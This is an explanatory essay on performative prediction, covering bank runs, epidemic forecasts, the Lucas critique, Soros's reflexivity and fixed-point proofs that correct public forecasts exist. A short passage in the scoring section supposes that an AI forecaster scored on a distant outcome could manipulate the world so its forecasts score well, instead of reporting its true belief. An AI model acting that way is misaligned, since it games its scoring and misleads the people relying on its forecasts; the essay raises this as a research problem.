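# Performative prediction: forecasts that change the outcomes they forecast, and why the time horizon matters

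## How a forecast can change what it forecasts

A performative prediction is a prediction that changes the probability of the outcome it predicts. If a newspaper forecasts that a bank will fail, depositors may rush to withdraw their money, which may cause the bank to fail. If a health agency forecasts a severe epidemic, people may stay at home, and the epidemic may turn out mild. Sociologists were writing about such forecasts by the 1940s and economists by the 1950s, and philosophers of science have argued since then about how to define them. Machine-learning researchers took up the problem around 2020, and their branch of the subject is also called "performative prediction".

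The usual starting point is a parable from Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In 1932, a rumour spreads that a sound and fairly liquid bank is insolvent. Enough depositors believe it to form long queues at the tellers' windows, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton, a sociologist, called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, meaning a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) breaks the run into steps. One depositor believes the bank is failing and withdraws. A second sees the withdrawal, comes to believe the same and withdraws too, so a third now has two withdrawals to go on. Each step makes the next more likely, so a small disturbance at the start can be enough to cause a run.

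Merton worried most about what happens after a false prophecy fulfils itself. Whoever spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof of having been right all along, and Merton called the result a "reign of error". His main target was racial prejudice. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers, and exclusion left many of those workers with little other than strikebreaking to live on. In industries where unions did admit Black workers, Black strikebreaking almost disappeared, and Merton took this as evidence that exclusion had caused it.

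Publishing a self-defeating forecast makes the forecast outcome less likely. Merton mentioned this type only in a footnote, calling it a "suicidal prophecy", but an epidemic warning that people heed is a clear example. In *A note on the effects of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics*, Record and Pershing (2020) took the simplest standard model of an epidemic and let people reduce their contacts when the forecast peak of infections was high. With their settings, the actual peak was about 12 percent lower than with no reaction, compared with about 8 percent lower when people reacted to current infections instead. Exaggerated forecasts could lower the peak further, and forecasts that were too low raised it again. The percentages come from a toy model, but the pattern held across the settings they tried.

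Record and Pershing's real example is Covid-19. The US and UK governments took major action only after researchers at Imperial College projected millions of deaths without social distancing, and the epidemic then departed from the worst-case figures. Record and Pershing call those figures a projection, meaning an estimate of what follows if people behave in a stated way. A projection is not wrong just because people behave differently, but a forecast can be, because it is a claim about what will actually happen, including how people react.

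### What counts as self-fulfilling

A forecast is self-fulfilling only if it makes the predicted outcome more likely than it would otherwise have been, and self-defeating only if it makes that outcome less likely. Many forecasts come true without being self-fulfilling. For example, predicting that the sun will rise tomorrow has no effect on whether it rises.

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, argues that the test for a reflexive prediction should be stated in probabilities, and uses an election to show why. Decided voters favour Smith over Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters plan to toss coins. Jones wins only if all ten tosses go his way, a chance of less than 0.1 percent. Then an analyst announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones. This puts Jones ahead by nine, with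 a chance of winning above 99.9 percent. Earlier philosophers had required the announcement to be sufficient to change the result. This forecast would fail that test because either candidate could still win, with or without the announcement, and almost no forecast in the social sciences would pass it.

The word "without" is somewhat ambiguous. Kopec compares issuing a forecast with keeping quiet. Biggs compares one belief with another, asking whether a student would have done worse if the teacher had thought them mediocre instead of gifted. Silence is the natural alternative for a newspaper deciding whether to print a story, but for a forecaster who has to produce a number every week, the alternative is a different number. Most of the mathematics of performative prediction compares one forecast with another in this way.

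Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, objects to all counterfactual definitions because nobody can observe what would have happened. Harel would instead compare how well a theory predicts in two periods. In a common example from this literature, an economist forecasts a wheat glut and a fall in its price, growers believe the forecast and switch land to other crops, and the glut never comes. If the economist's theory predicted well before growers took notice and badly afterwards, their reaction is a plausible cause. The comparison can therefore help detect such reactions, but Harel's definition also requires the reaction to be enough to cause the failure. The comparison alone cannot establish that, because other things will have changed between the two periods.

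### Routes from forecast to outcome

A forecast affects an outcome through whoever or whatever acts on it. The most familiar examples are people who believe the forecast, such as depositors, voters and wheat growers.

Institutions act on forecasts too, and the person a forecast is about may never see it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of the machine-learning literature, gives an example from lending. A bank's model rates an applicant as likely to default, the bank charges a higher interest rate to cover the risk, and the higher rate can cause the default. The paper's hospital examples show that a forecast can either prevent or bring about the predicted outcome, depending on how staff respond. If a model flags a discharged patient as likely to return, the hospital may arrange follow-up care that prevents the return. Doctors may also withdraw life-saving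 treatment from a patient because a model predicts a high chance of death, and the patient then dies.

Software can also act on a forecast without human involvement. Harel revisits a 1956 example by the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, in which a computer predicts that a missile will miss its target, the prediction reaches the missile as new instructions, and the missile changes course and hits. Another philosopher, Roger Buck, replied that a missile obeys orders and has no beliefs, so the case does not belong in the same category as the wheat growers. Harel concludes that they were using different definitions, which seems right. Belief matters when studying how people respond to science, but not when studying how far an outcome's probability moves when the forecast moves. The latter subject includes both the missile and a lender whose software sets interest rates directly from a risk score.

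A forecast can't change a hurricane's track, but it can change the damage the hurricane does. This blurs the line Merton drew when he thought the phenomenon was peculiar to human affairs, because predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Molina and Rudik (2024), in *The Social Value of Hurricane Forecasts*, studied the 31 hurricanes that made landfall in the continental United States between 2005 and 2022. Counties with a forecast of hurricane-force winds received $36 million more in federal money for protective measures than counties with a forecast of weaker winds. Where the forecast wind speed was 10 metres per second too low, damage in the county was about $220 million higher than under a perfect forecast, after adjusting for the wind and rain that actually arrived. They estimate that better forecasts since 2007 have cut the total cost of hurricanes by 19 percent.

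Harel adds cases from the natural sciences. Decades ago, many scientists expected the snow leopard to die out soon. Governments and conservation groups reacted, and in 2017 the International Union for Conservation of Nature declared the species no longer endangered. In a made-up case, a physicist correctly calculates that an asteroid will strike Earth in 100 days and that no existing technology can stop it. An engineer hears the news and invents a technology that can. The asteroid obeys the same physics as the comet, but somebody had a reason to interfere with the asteroid and found a way to do it in time.

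### The response function

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, use a function to describe how outcomes depend on forecasts. If a forecaster publishes probability p for an outcome that either happens or doesn't, the response function f gives the outcome's true probability after publication, f(p).

Suppose that after a forecast of p, the true probability that a certain bank fails this year is f(p) = 0.2 + 0.5p. After a forecast of zero, the bank still has a 20 percent chance of failing, since banks also fail for other reasons. After a forecast of 80 percent, the chance is 60 percent. The slope of the line, written α, measures the forecaster's influence. Here α is 0.5, so every ten percentage points added to the forecast add five to the true probability. A positive slope means that higher forecasts make the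 outcome more likely, as in a bank run. A negative slope means that they make it less likely, as when people heed an epidemic warning. For a hurricane's track the slope is zero, because the forecast doesn't affect where the storm goes.

A fixed point is a forecast that is correct once its own effect is counted, so that f(p) = p. For this bank it is 40 percent, because announcing 40 percent makes the actual chance 40 percent. Any line f(p) = b + αp with a slope other than 1 crosses f(p) = p exactly once, at p = b/(1 − α). The table compares the bank with a flat line and a downward-sloping line that have the same fixed point.

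| Forecast | True probability, α = 0.5 | True probability, α = 0 | True probability, α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the forecaster announces 80 percent, which is 40 points above the fixed point in every column. The gap between the forecast and the true probability, however, is 20 points in the first column, 40 in the second and 60 in the third. In general, the gap is (1 − α) times the distance from the fixed point. An upward slope of less than 1 therefore makes a bad forecast look better than it is, and a downward slope makes it look worse. The first case is a mild version of Merton's reign of error.

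Response functions need not be straight. Oesterheld and colleagues give a bank-run example with a curve that has three fixed points, at 10, 60 and 90 percent. A newspaper could publish any of the three and be exactly right. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to another, though the bank's depositors certainly would. (A curve without jumps always has at least one fixed point; one with jumps may have none.)

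The last factor is the horizon, the time between a forecast and the outcome it is scored against. The same kind of outcome can have a different response function at each horizon. A forecast of tomorrow's Covid cases leaves almost no time for anyone to change them, while a forecast for next winter leaves time for a vaccination campaign. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) cites a team of Covid forecasters who kept to short horizons because they expected still-unknown changes in health policy to make little difference over that time. It is less clear whether a forecast's influence generally grows with the horizon, since people have more time to react to the forecast but also more time to forget it.

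### Scoring a forecaster

People who pay or grade forecasters need a rule for scoring forecasts against outcomes. A common one is the quadratic score, or Brier score. A forecaster who gives an outcome probability p receives −(p − y)², where y is 1 if the outcome happens and 0 if it does not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is −1.

Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 40 percent chance that a hurricane's eye will pass over a certain city. The response function is flat, so the chance stays at 40 percent whatever the forecaster announces. An honest forecast of 0.4 scores −0.36 if the eye passes over the city and −0.16 if it misses, for an average of −0.24. An exaggerated forecast of 0.8 scores −0.04 if the eye passes over the city and −0.64 if it misses, for an average of −0.40. A forecast of 0.5 averages −0.25, slightly worse than the honest forecast.

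The same holds for every other number the forecaster might try. If the true probability is q, the expected score is

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which reaches its maximum of zero when p = q. A proper scoring rule is one under which an honest forecast has the best expected score, provided the forecast cannot affect the outcome. The quadratic score is proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to whatever happened. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the logarithmic score is the negative of the cross-entropy loss that developers use to train large language models.

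Boeken and colleagues trace an explicit statement of this proviso to a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. They note that most work on scoring rules makes the same assumption. Without it, q becomes f(p), and the forecaster can influence the second term of the formula, which penalizes the uncertainty of the outcome itself. This penalty is 0.25 when the outcome is a coin toss, 0.09 when its probability is 10 or 90 percent, and zero when it is certain. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, built a model of this situation in which proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world with their predictions.

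Suppose someone scores a forecaster, human or AI, on an outcome ten years away, which is long enough for the forecast to help shape that outcome. The forecaster might report the probability it believes, or choose the forecast that makes the world easier to predict.

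## Soros and others: events that react to forecasts cannot be forecast reliably

Long before anyone asked how to score a forecaster who can affect the outcome, some economists and philosophers argued that nobody can forecast such outcomes reliably. The best-known version of this view comes from the investor George Soros, who uses the term "reflexivity" to mean that people's beliefs and the situation those beliefs are about affect each other. The argument itself goes back at least to 1928.

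### Morgenstern's paradox and Popper's Oedipus effect

In the 1920s, the Harvard Economic Service issued business forecasts based on three curves tracking speculation, business and money. The Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern wrote a book against such forecasts during a stay at Harvard and published it in Austria in 1928. As Walter Friedman (2014) recounts in *Fortune Tellers*, Morgenstern thought the economy was too complex to show the regular patterns the forecasts relied on. He also held that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure". For example, if everyone believes share prices will fall in October, they sell in September, and the fall comes a month early.

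Morgenstern used the example of Professor Moriarty pursuing Sherlock Holmes, who takes the train to Dover. If Moriarty expects Holmes to go all the way to Dover, he will wait there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work this out too and wait at the earlier station, so Holmes should stay on to Dover, and so on without end. Morgenstern thought the paradox was insoluble, and that an economy full of people guessing at each other's guesses was worse.

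In 1944, Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann published a solution to the paradox in their book on game theory. They put numbers on what Holmes and Moriarty each stood to gain or lose, and found that both men should choose at random, with Holmes going on to Dover with probability 40 percent and Moriarty with probability 60 percent. Each man then does equally well at either station, so neither has a reason to change his plan even if he knows the other's probabilities. A newspaper could print "40 percent chance that Holmes goes to Dover" and still be right after both men read it, whereas a forecast naming a single station would fail.

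Morgenstern's argument also assumes that people's reactions always work against the forecast. In a bank run they work in its favour, and sometimes people cannot agree on which way they go. In 2008, after forecasters had sharply cut their figures for Germany and the world economy, critics worried that gloomy forecasts would fulfil themselves. Nierhaus (2008), in *Do we need a moratorium on forecasts?*, replied for the Ifo Institute, a German forecasting body, that forecasts help politicians take countermeasures. The critics feared that forecasts would deepen the recession, and Ifo hoped they would soften it. (Morgenstern had other objections too. *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020) lists small samples and data too uneven for statistical inference, but these would trouble a forecaster whose forecasts nobody read.)

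In *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper used the name "Oedipus effect" for the influence of a prediction on the predicted event, whether it helps to bring the event about or to prevent it. In the Greek myth, an oracle's prophecy that Oedipus will kill his father sets off the events that lead him to do so. Popper thought for a time that the effect separated the social sciences from the natural sciences, but he gave this up because in biology too, expectations help to bring about what is expected. He still held that all sciences should use the same method. *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never managed to reconcile this view with the Oedipus effect. Soros, whom Popper tutored at the London School of Economics, disagreed with him that all sciences should use the same method.

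### The Lucas critique

In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), the economist Robert Lucas made a more precise argument, which changed how macroeconomists work. He criticized the practice of estimating equations from past data and then using them to simulate a new policy. The equations summarize people's decisions, which depend on what people expect, and their expectations depend on the policy in force. A new policy therefore changes the equations. The people in Lucas's argument react to a policy, and most of them never see a forecast. But governments choose policies partly based on forecasts, and a government that acts on its model's forecast may change the behaviour the forecast assumed.

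One of Lucas's examples is the Phillips curve, the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. The main models of the time implied that a government could buy permanently lower unemployment with permanently higher inflation. In Lucas's account, a producer sees the price of its own goods rise and cannot tell whether demand for those goods has gone up or all prices are rising. It assumes a bit of both and produces somewhat more. Output is therefore above its trend only when prices are higher than people expected:

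output − trend = k × (actual prices − expected prices)

All the quantities are in logarithms. While average inflation stays the same, the data show what looks like a stable trade-off between inflation and output. If the government raises inflation permanently, people come to expect it, and the extra output disappears. k also shrinks if the general price level becomes more erratic, because producers learn to read less into a rise in their own prices.

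Lucas also worked out how large the error could be for a tax credit on investment. He assumed a 14 percent interest rate and equipment that loses 15 percent of its value each year. Owning a $100 machine for a year then costs $29, which is the $114 purchase price with interest minus the $85 the machine is still worth. A permanent 10 percent credit lowers the value of both new and used machines, so the yearly cost falls by 10 percent, to $26.10.

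Now suppose the credit lasts one year at a time, with gaps averaging five years. While it is on, a firm pays $90 for a machine that will be worth $85 next year, when the credit has gone, so the yearly cost is $17.60. While it is off, the yearly cost is $30.70, because there is a one-in-five chance that the credit will return and push down the value of used machines. Switching the credit on now saves the firm $13.10 instead of $2.90, about 4.5 times as much. Economists who treated every credit as permanent, as a leading study had done, could underestimate the effect of a temporary one by about that factor. Lucas expected a model with more realistic delays to give a somewhat smaller factor.

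Lucas still praised the short-term forecasts of the big economic models and expected them to get better. Forecasters kept re-estimating their equations and correcting them for recent errors, and Lucas modeled this practice with coefficients that drift in small random steps. The drift hardly matters over one quarter but adds up over many years, so a model can forecast next quarter well and be useless for simulating the distant future. He thought part of the drift came from people slowly adapting to new conditions. But some reactions are immediate. When the government announces a tax surcharge as temporary, people immediately change the share of their income that they spend, which makes even short-term forecasts less accurate.

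The drift argument explains why forecast errors grow with the horizon. It does not show whether a forecast's influence also grows, because errors can accumulate even if nobody reacts to the forecast.

Lucas thought economists could forecast the effects of a new policy only if the policy follows a rule the public understands, because economists can then work out how people will respond to the rule. If the government acts without any announced pattern, he saw no prospect of a model ever forecasting the response.

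### Soros's theory of reflexivity

Soros set out his theory in *The Alchemy of Finance* (1987) and stated it more fully in *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle* (2014), an essay for the *Journal of Economic Methodology*. The theory rests on two principles. Fallibility means that people who take part in a situation never understand it perfectly. Reflexivity means that their imperfect views influence the situation through their actions.

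According to Soros, people think both to understand the world (the cognitive function) and to change it to their advantage (the manipulative function). When they do both at once, they are trying to understand something that their own thinking is changing. The statement "It is raining" is true or false whatever anyone believes, but "I love you" affects the person who hears it, and their response may change the speaker's feelings.

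Soros contrasts reflexivity with the liar's paradox, the sentence "This sentence is false", because the paradox is a timeless contradiction, while a reflexive process unfolds over time and produces uncertainty. In his account, negative feedback brings people's views and the facts closer together, and if it continues long enough it may lead to the equilibrium of economics textbooks. With positive feedback, optimism improves the facts, and the better facts increase optimism further. Expectations rise faster than the facts, so the gap widens until people can no longer ignore it.

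Skidelsky (2001) notes in *The World on a String* that Soros took the conglomerate boom of the 1960s as his model. Conglomerates grew by buying other companies, and investors paid high prices for their shares because their earnings per share kept growing. A high share price could itself produce the growth that seemed to justify it.

A conglomerate earns $10 million a year and has 10 million shares, so it earns $1 per share. Investors expect fast growth and pay $30 a share, which is 30 times earnings. The conglomerate then buys a dull company that also earns $10 million but sells for only 10 times earnings, or $100 million, and pays with 3.33 million new shares. It now earns $20 million on 13.33 million shares, or $1.50 per share. Earnings per share have risen by 50 percent, although neither business has improved. Investors see the growth they expected, so they keep paying 30 times earnings,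 and the share price rises to $45.

To repeat this growth, the conglomerate has to buy companies earning $20 million, then $40 million, doubling each time. Eventually it runs out of companies to buy, or a deal fails. If investors then decide it is an ordinary company worth 10 times earnings, its shares lose two-thirds of their value. Acquisitions also stop helping, because its shares are now priced at the same multiple of earnings as the companies it would buy. The investors who predicted no growth are now right, just as those who predicted fast growth were right before. *The Merger Mystery* describes a milder version at General Electric, where an unusually high price-to-earnings ratio helped pay for steady acquisitions, which kept earnings growing.

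Soros's chart of a typical boom and bust has eight stages. Earnings begin to improve before investors notice. Then investors notice, and their expectations strengthen the trend. A setback may test it. If the trend survives, conviction grows, and expectations rise further above reality until it can no longer sustain them. In the "twilight period" that follows, people keep investing although they no longer believe in the boom. Prices then crash, and finally recover a little. The bust is faster than the boom because falling prices force people who bought with borrowed money to sell.

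In *Financial Markets*, the transcript of a 2009 lecture, Soros (2012) dates the turning point of the conglomerate boom to when Leasco, a conglomerate, failed to take over a large bank. Problems that the boom had hidden came to light, and earnings collapsed. The president of Ogden, another conglomerate, told Soros, "I have no audience to play to."

Lending can work the same way. In the 1970s, banks compared the debts of countries such as Brazil with their national income or exports to judge whether the countries could repay. More lending improved these ratios, which looked like objective facts, and the better ratios encouraged more lending. The United States raised interest rates in 1980 to fight inflation, and the lending bubble burst in 1982.

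### From "forecasts have effects" to "forecasting is impossible"

Writers on this subject often treat three different claims as one: that forecasts have effects, that these effects make outcomes indeterminate, and that they make forecasting impossible.

Everyone in this dispute accepts that forecasts have effects. Soros grants that his critics are partly right to say he is stating the obvious, but he thinks the point is still worth making because economists have gone to great lengths to avoid it.

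Whether the effects make outcomes indeterminate depends on what "indeterminate" means. In the bank-run example with three fixed points, the state of the bank alone does not determine how likely it is to fail, because that also depends on the forecast. But once the newspaper has published a number, the response function gives a definite probability. Soros makes the stronger claim that in many situations there is no stable response function, because people act on their theories of the world, and those theories keep changing. He borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, where the probabilities are known, and uncertainty, where they are not. Soros attributes uncertainty in human affairs mainly to fallibility, and treats reflexivity as only one of its sources. If he is right, much of the difficulty of forecasting would remain even if nobody published a forecast.

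The claim that forecasting is impossible does not follow from either of the other two claims. A forecaster who knows the response function can announce a fixed point, which is a forecast that comes true after people react to it. Two papers published in 1954 proved that such forecasts exist for a wide range of reactions. A forecaster who doesn't know how people will react may well be wrong, but so may one who doesn't know some other important fact.

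Soros thinks statistics work well enough for everyday events "near equilibrium", and that even in a bubble the order of the stages is predictable. He considers it unpredictable how long each stage will last and whether the boom will survive a given test. In a paper on the same theme, he calls the point at which positive feedback turns negative "inherently unpredictable". His own record fits this. He expected the emerging-market crisis of 1997–98 to end the credit boom he called the "super-bubble", but it kept growing for about ten years. In 2008 he got the general direction of the markets right but took positions too large to withstand the swings, and had to cut them at the wrong times. A forecaster in his position can do reasonably well at predicting that a boom will end but badly at predicting when, which seriously limits any forecast with a date attached.

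### Rational expectations as a reply

In 1961 the economist John Muth proposed "rational expectations", an assumption that builds people's reactions into the forecast. Under this assumption, the probabilities people act on are the true ones, given the information they have. Suppose wheat growers who expect a price of e dollars a bushel plant an amount that makes the actual price 9 − e/2. If they believe a forecast of $8, they plant too much and the price is $5. If they believe a forecast of $2, they plant too little and the price is $8. The only forecast that comes true is $6, which an economist can find by solving e = 9 − e/2.

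Economists can do the same with large models. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* used two existing models of the American economy, including one from the St. Louis Federal Reserve, to simulate different rates of money growth while letting people's expectations adjust to each. This shows the method is practical, but not that real people adjust this way.

Soros objects that rational expectations theory assumes everyone will converge on a single correct set of expectations. To find it, people would have to know what everyone else will decide, and many of those decisions have not been made yet. The conglomerate example supports him up to a point. Expecting growth and expecting no growth were each self-confirming for a time, and assuming that investors are rational doesn't determine which they will expect. Frydman and Goldberg (2013), in *Fallibility in formal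 macroeconomics and finance theory*, agree with Soros that standard models assume away the kind of fallibility he has in mind. Their alternative, "imperfect knowledge economics", allows for it in mathematical models.

Some rational-expectations economists also object to Lucas's own method. Grossman's *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* builds on a finding by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon that the method is open to the Lucas critique. Roughly, the method treats a policy change as a surprise from outside the model, but people who understand how governments choose policies will expect some of the changes.

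Lucas claimed less for rational expectations than Soros's attack suggests. He wrote that economists can predict people's responses only when they share those people's view of the shocks that people have to forecast. He doubted that anyone could accurately assess the American investment tax credit of 1962, because the policy was new and firms had no settled rule to go by. So Lucas and Soros agree that people's reactions are easier to forecast in familiar situations than in new ones, and disagree mainly about how much of economic life is familiar. The crisis of 2008 supports Soros's view, since risk models that had worked in normal times failed, but Lucas can point to the many ordinary quarters that the models forecast well.

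A similar division has appeared in machine learning. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that an algorithm can learn to make calibrated predictions however people react to them, even if a small change in a prediction can cause a large change in their reactions. "Calibrated" means that events given a 40 percent chance happen 40 percent of the time. The algorithm learns by making predictions and observing the results, and the proof assumes that people keep reacting in the same way. This assumption may be reasonable for a hospital that scores thousands of patients a year, but it is much less reasonable for the end of a credit boom, the sort of event Soros cares about most.

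De Unánue and Sobrino (2026), in *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice*, take a view closer to Soros's. They discuss a prosecutor's office that uses a machine-learning score to decide which cases to take first. The score affects which witnesses the office interviews and which evidence it analyses, so it changes which cases are strong. They advise institutions to keep monitoring and retraining such models, and to compare them with what the institution did before, instead of looking for an equilibrium. This seems like good advice, but a model that needs constant retraining may still forecast next month's cases well, so the need for retraining is not evidence that forecasting is impossible.

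### Testing reflexivity

Economists also object that reflexivity, as Soros states it, yields few testable predictions. In his model, a boom can stop at any stage and each stage can last any length of time, and he says that real bubbles rarely follow the model exactly. It is hard to think of a price history that would refute it. Soros accepts much of this, and writes that by Popper's standards his theory is pseudo-scientific, as is its main rival, the efficient market hypothesis (that prices reflect all available information).

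One reply Soros gives is that nobody can test social theories as strictly as physical ones, because people who believe a social theory may change the facts it is about. Kopec raises a related difficulty: if a theory's prediction helped to cause an outcome, it is unclear how far the outcome supports the theory. This is a reason to be careful with the evidence, but it doesn't excuse a theory from making predictions. (Soros first presented the problem as peculiar to situations with thinking participants. In a postscript he agrees with Beinhocker (2013) that reflexivity should not be attributed to the social sciences alone.)

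Some of the theory can be tested. It implies that busts should be faster than booms where people have borrowed heavily, and Soros notes that currency markets lack this asymmetry. He also thinks the theory partly explains "fat tails", the finding that very large price moves are more common than a bell curve would suggest, though other theories can explain them too. Statisticians have since tried to estimate directly how much market activity is a reaction to earlier market activity.

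Soros's other reply is his record as an investor. He compares his own expectations with market prices, bets on the difference, and re-examines his view when prices go against him. He reports that this worked in public markets but failed in private equity, where he could not readily sell his holdings. Skidelsky thinks Soros acted largely on instinct and judgment and worked out the reasons later. We cannot tell from one investor's results whether his theory or his talent produced them. Soros sees a tension between claiming to predict better than his rivals and calling markets inherently unpredictable. He answers that his predictions are conjectures, which he drops when they fail. This is a reasonable way to forecast under uncertainty, but it would make little sense if forecasting were impossible.

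## Correct public forecasts exist even when people react to them

In 1954, economists published two replies to the claim that nobody can correctly forecast a social event in public. Grunberg and Modigliani's *The Predictability of Social Events* considered a commodity whose suppliers read price forecasts, and Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and Underdog Effects and the Possibility of Election Predictions* considered voters who read election forecasts. Both showed that if the outcome changes gradually as the forecast changes, and has an upper and a lower limit, then at least one forecast will be correct after everyone has reacted to it.

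The result links private forecasts, which the forecaster keeps secret so that nobody can react to them, with public forecasts, which people can read. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) reports that Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties in forecasting social events are those of private forecasts. An economist may fail to forecast the wheat price because the economy is complicated, but in their view, if a correct private forecast is possible, a correct public forecast is possible too.

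### An election forecast that survives publication

Suppose 55 percent of voters would choose Smith over Jones if nobody published a forecast. Bandwagon voters move towards the candidate the forecast puts ahead, and underdog voters move towards the one it puts behind. There are more bandwagon voters here, so Smith's actual share rises by 2 points for every 10 points the forecast puts Smith above 50 percent.

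If the pollster publishes a forecast of 55 percent for Smith, Smith gets 56. If the pollster anticipates this and publishes 56, Smith gets 56.2, so that forecast is also wrong. The pollster can avoid the endless revisions that Morgenstern described by solving p = 55 + 0.2(p − 50), which gives 56.25 percent. If the pollster publishes that figure, Smith gets exactly that share. If underdog voters are more numerous by the same margin, the correct forecast is about 54.2 percent.

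The response function gives the actual result for each forecast. If it has no jumps, a correct forecast exists, even if the function isn't a straight line. Its graph fits in a square, with the forecast along the bottom and the result up the side, both running from 0 to 100 percent. On the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, the forecast equals the result. At the left edge, the forecast is 0 percent and the result cannot be lower, so the curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge, the forecast is 100 percent and the result cannot be higher, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. A curve without jumps therefore has to meet the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point is correct.

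Let g(p) = f(p) − p, where p and f(p) are between 0 and 1. Then g(0) is at least 0 and g(1) is at most 0. If f is continuous, so is g, and by the intermediate value theorem g(p) = 0 for some p, which means f(p) = p.

The proof holds whether people's reactions help the forecast or work against it. Suppose voters favor underdogs so strongly that, for forecasts near 50 percent, each percentage point above 50 lowers Smith's vote share by five percentage points. If the forecast were 52 percent, Smith would get only 45 percent. But a forecast of about 50.8 percent would be correct, and Smith would win.

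### More than two outcomes

With three candidates, the possible forecasts fill a triangle. Each corner stands for one candidate getting all the votes, and each point inside stands for a split of the votes among all three. "Above the diagonal" no longer has a meaning, so the proof needs a theorem by L. E. J. Brouwer. It states that a continuous function from a set to itself maps at least one point to itself if the set is bounded, includes its own edges and contains the straight line between any two of its points.

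Brouwer's theorem applies to the triangle of forecasts. Voters' reactions map each forecast to an actual result, which is also a point in the triangle. If the result varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must equal the result it produces. This depends on the triangle having no hole, since rotating a ring by a quarter turn is continuous but moves every point in it.

Oesterheld and colleagues use the same theorem for forecasts over any finite number of outcomes. They also use a theorem by Stefan Banach to show that there is only one fixed point if any change in the forecast changes the true probabilities by no more than a constant fraction (less than 1) of that change.

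Neither 1954 paper relied on the forecaster finding the correct forecast by trial and error. The philosopher Roger Buck read the theorem that way, and Grunberg and Modigliani corrected him in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), calling it a tempting mistake. Trial and error can fail even when a correct forecast exists. In the earlier wheat example, the price was 9 − e/2 if growers expected e dollars, and solving the equation gives a correct forecast of $6. A forecaster who starts at $8 and keeps publishing the last result will publish $5, then $6.50, then $5.75, getting closer to $6. If growers react three times as strongly, so that the price is 15 − 1.5e, solving the equation still gives $6, but a forecaster who starts at $7 will publish $4.50, then $8.25, then $2.63, getting further away each time.

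### Three honest forecasts for one bank

In the bank-run example from Oesterheld and colleagues, the true probability of a run after a forecast of p is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The part after the first p is zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so these are the three fixed points. Other forecasts are slightly wrong.

| Forecast | True probability of a run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
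| 30% | 24.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

Suppose a newspaper covers 100 such banks. If it forecasts a 10 percent chance of a run at each, about 10 will have runs, and if it forecasts 90 percent, about 90 will. Either forecast would be honest and correct, even though the banks were the same in both cases before the newspaper published.

The slope of the curve shows what happens after a small mistake. It is 0.4 at the 10 percent fixed point and 0.64 at the 90 percent one. Near either of them, the true probability is closer to the fixed point than the forecast was, so a newspaper that replaces its forecast with the latest rate of runs will move towards the fixed point. At 60 percent the slope is 1.225, and the same practice moves the newspaper away. If it publishes 65 percent, the true figure is 66. Publishing 66 produces about 67, and the forecasts climb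 towards 90. From 55 percent they fall towards 10. The middle fixed point is therefore unstable. (Retraining a model on the results of its own predictions can produce the same drift.)

The newspaper would also have trouble noticing that its forecast was not a fixed point. Any forecast from 10 to 100 percent is within 5.4 points of the truth. With a forecast of 30 percent and 100 banks, chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five. So a good record is weak evidence that the newspaper's number was the only one it could have published.

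Palacio-Vera's own model helps explain why some situations have several fixed points. It contains "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and "hermits", who do the opposite. Depositors in a bank run are trackers, and drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam are hermits. With enough hermits, the model has a single stable equilibrium. A correct public forecast is then possible whenever a correct private one is, even if forecasters don't know how many people believe them, because people revise their expectations after each error.

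If everyone who reacts to a forecast is a tracker, a correct public forecast may be possible even when a correct private one is not. For example, when every depositor wants to do what the others do, the state of the bank may not determine what they do, but a public forecast that they all believe does. The forecaster's main problem is then getting depositors to believe the forecast, and publishing it is closer to making a decision than to reporting a fact.

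Oesterheld and colleagues suggest using an AI predictor that reports fixed points only where there is exactly one and it is desirable. This would avoid the bank's problem, but someone would first have to know enough about the response function to count its fixed points.

### Jumps and whole numbers

The 1954 proofs fail if the reaction jumps. Perdomo notes that school counsellors often give extra attention to students whose predicted chance of success falls below a fixed threshold. Suppose a school gives a tutor to every student with a forecast chance of graduating below 60 percent, and some students have an 80 percent chance of graduating with a tutor and a 50 percent chance without one. Any forecast below 60 percent gets these students a tutor and makes their true chance 80 percent, while any forecast of 60 percent or more leaves them without a tutor and a true chance of 50 percent. On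 the graph, the curve jumps over the diagonal without touching it, so no single forecast is correct.

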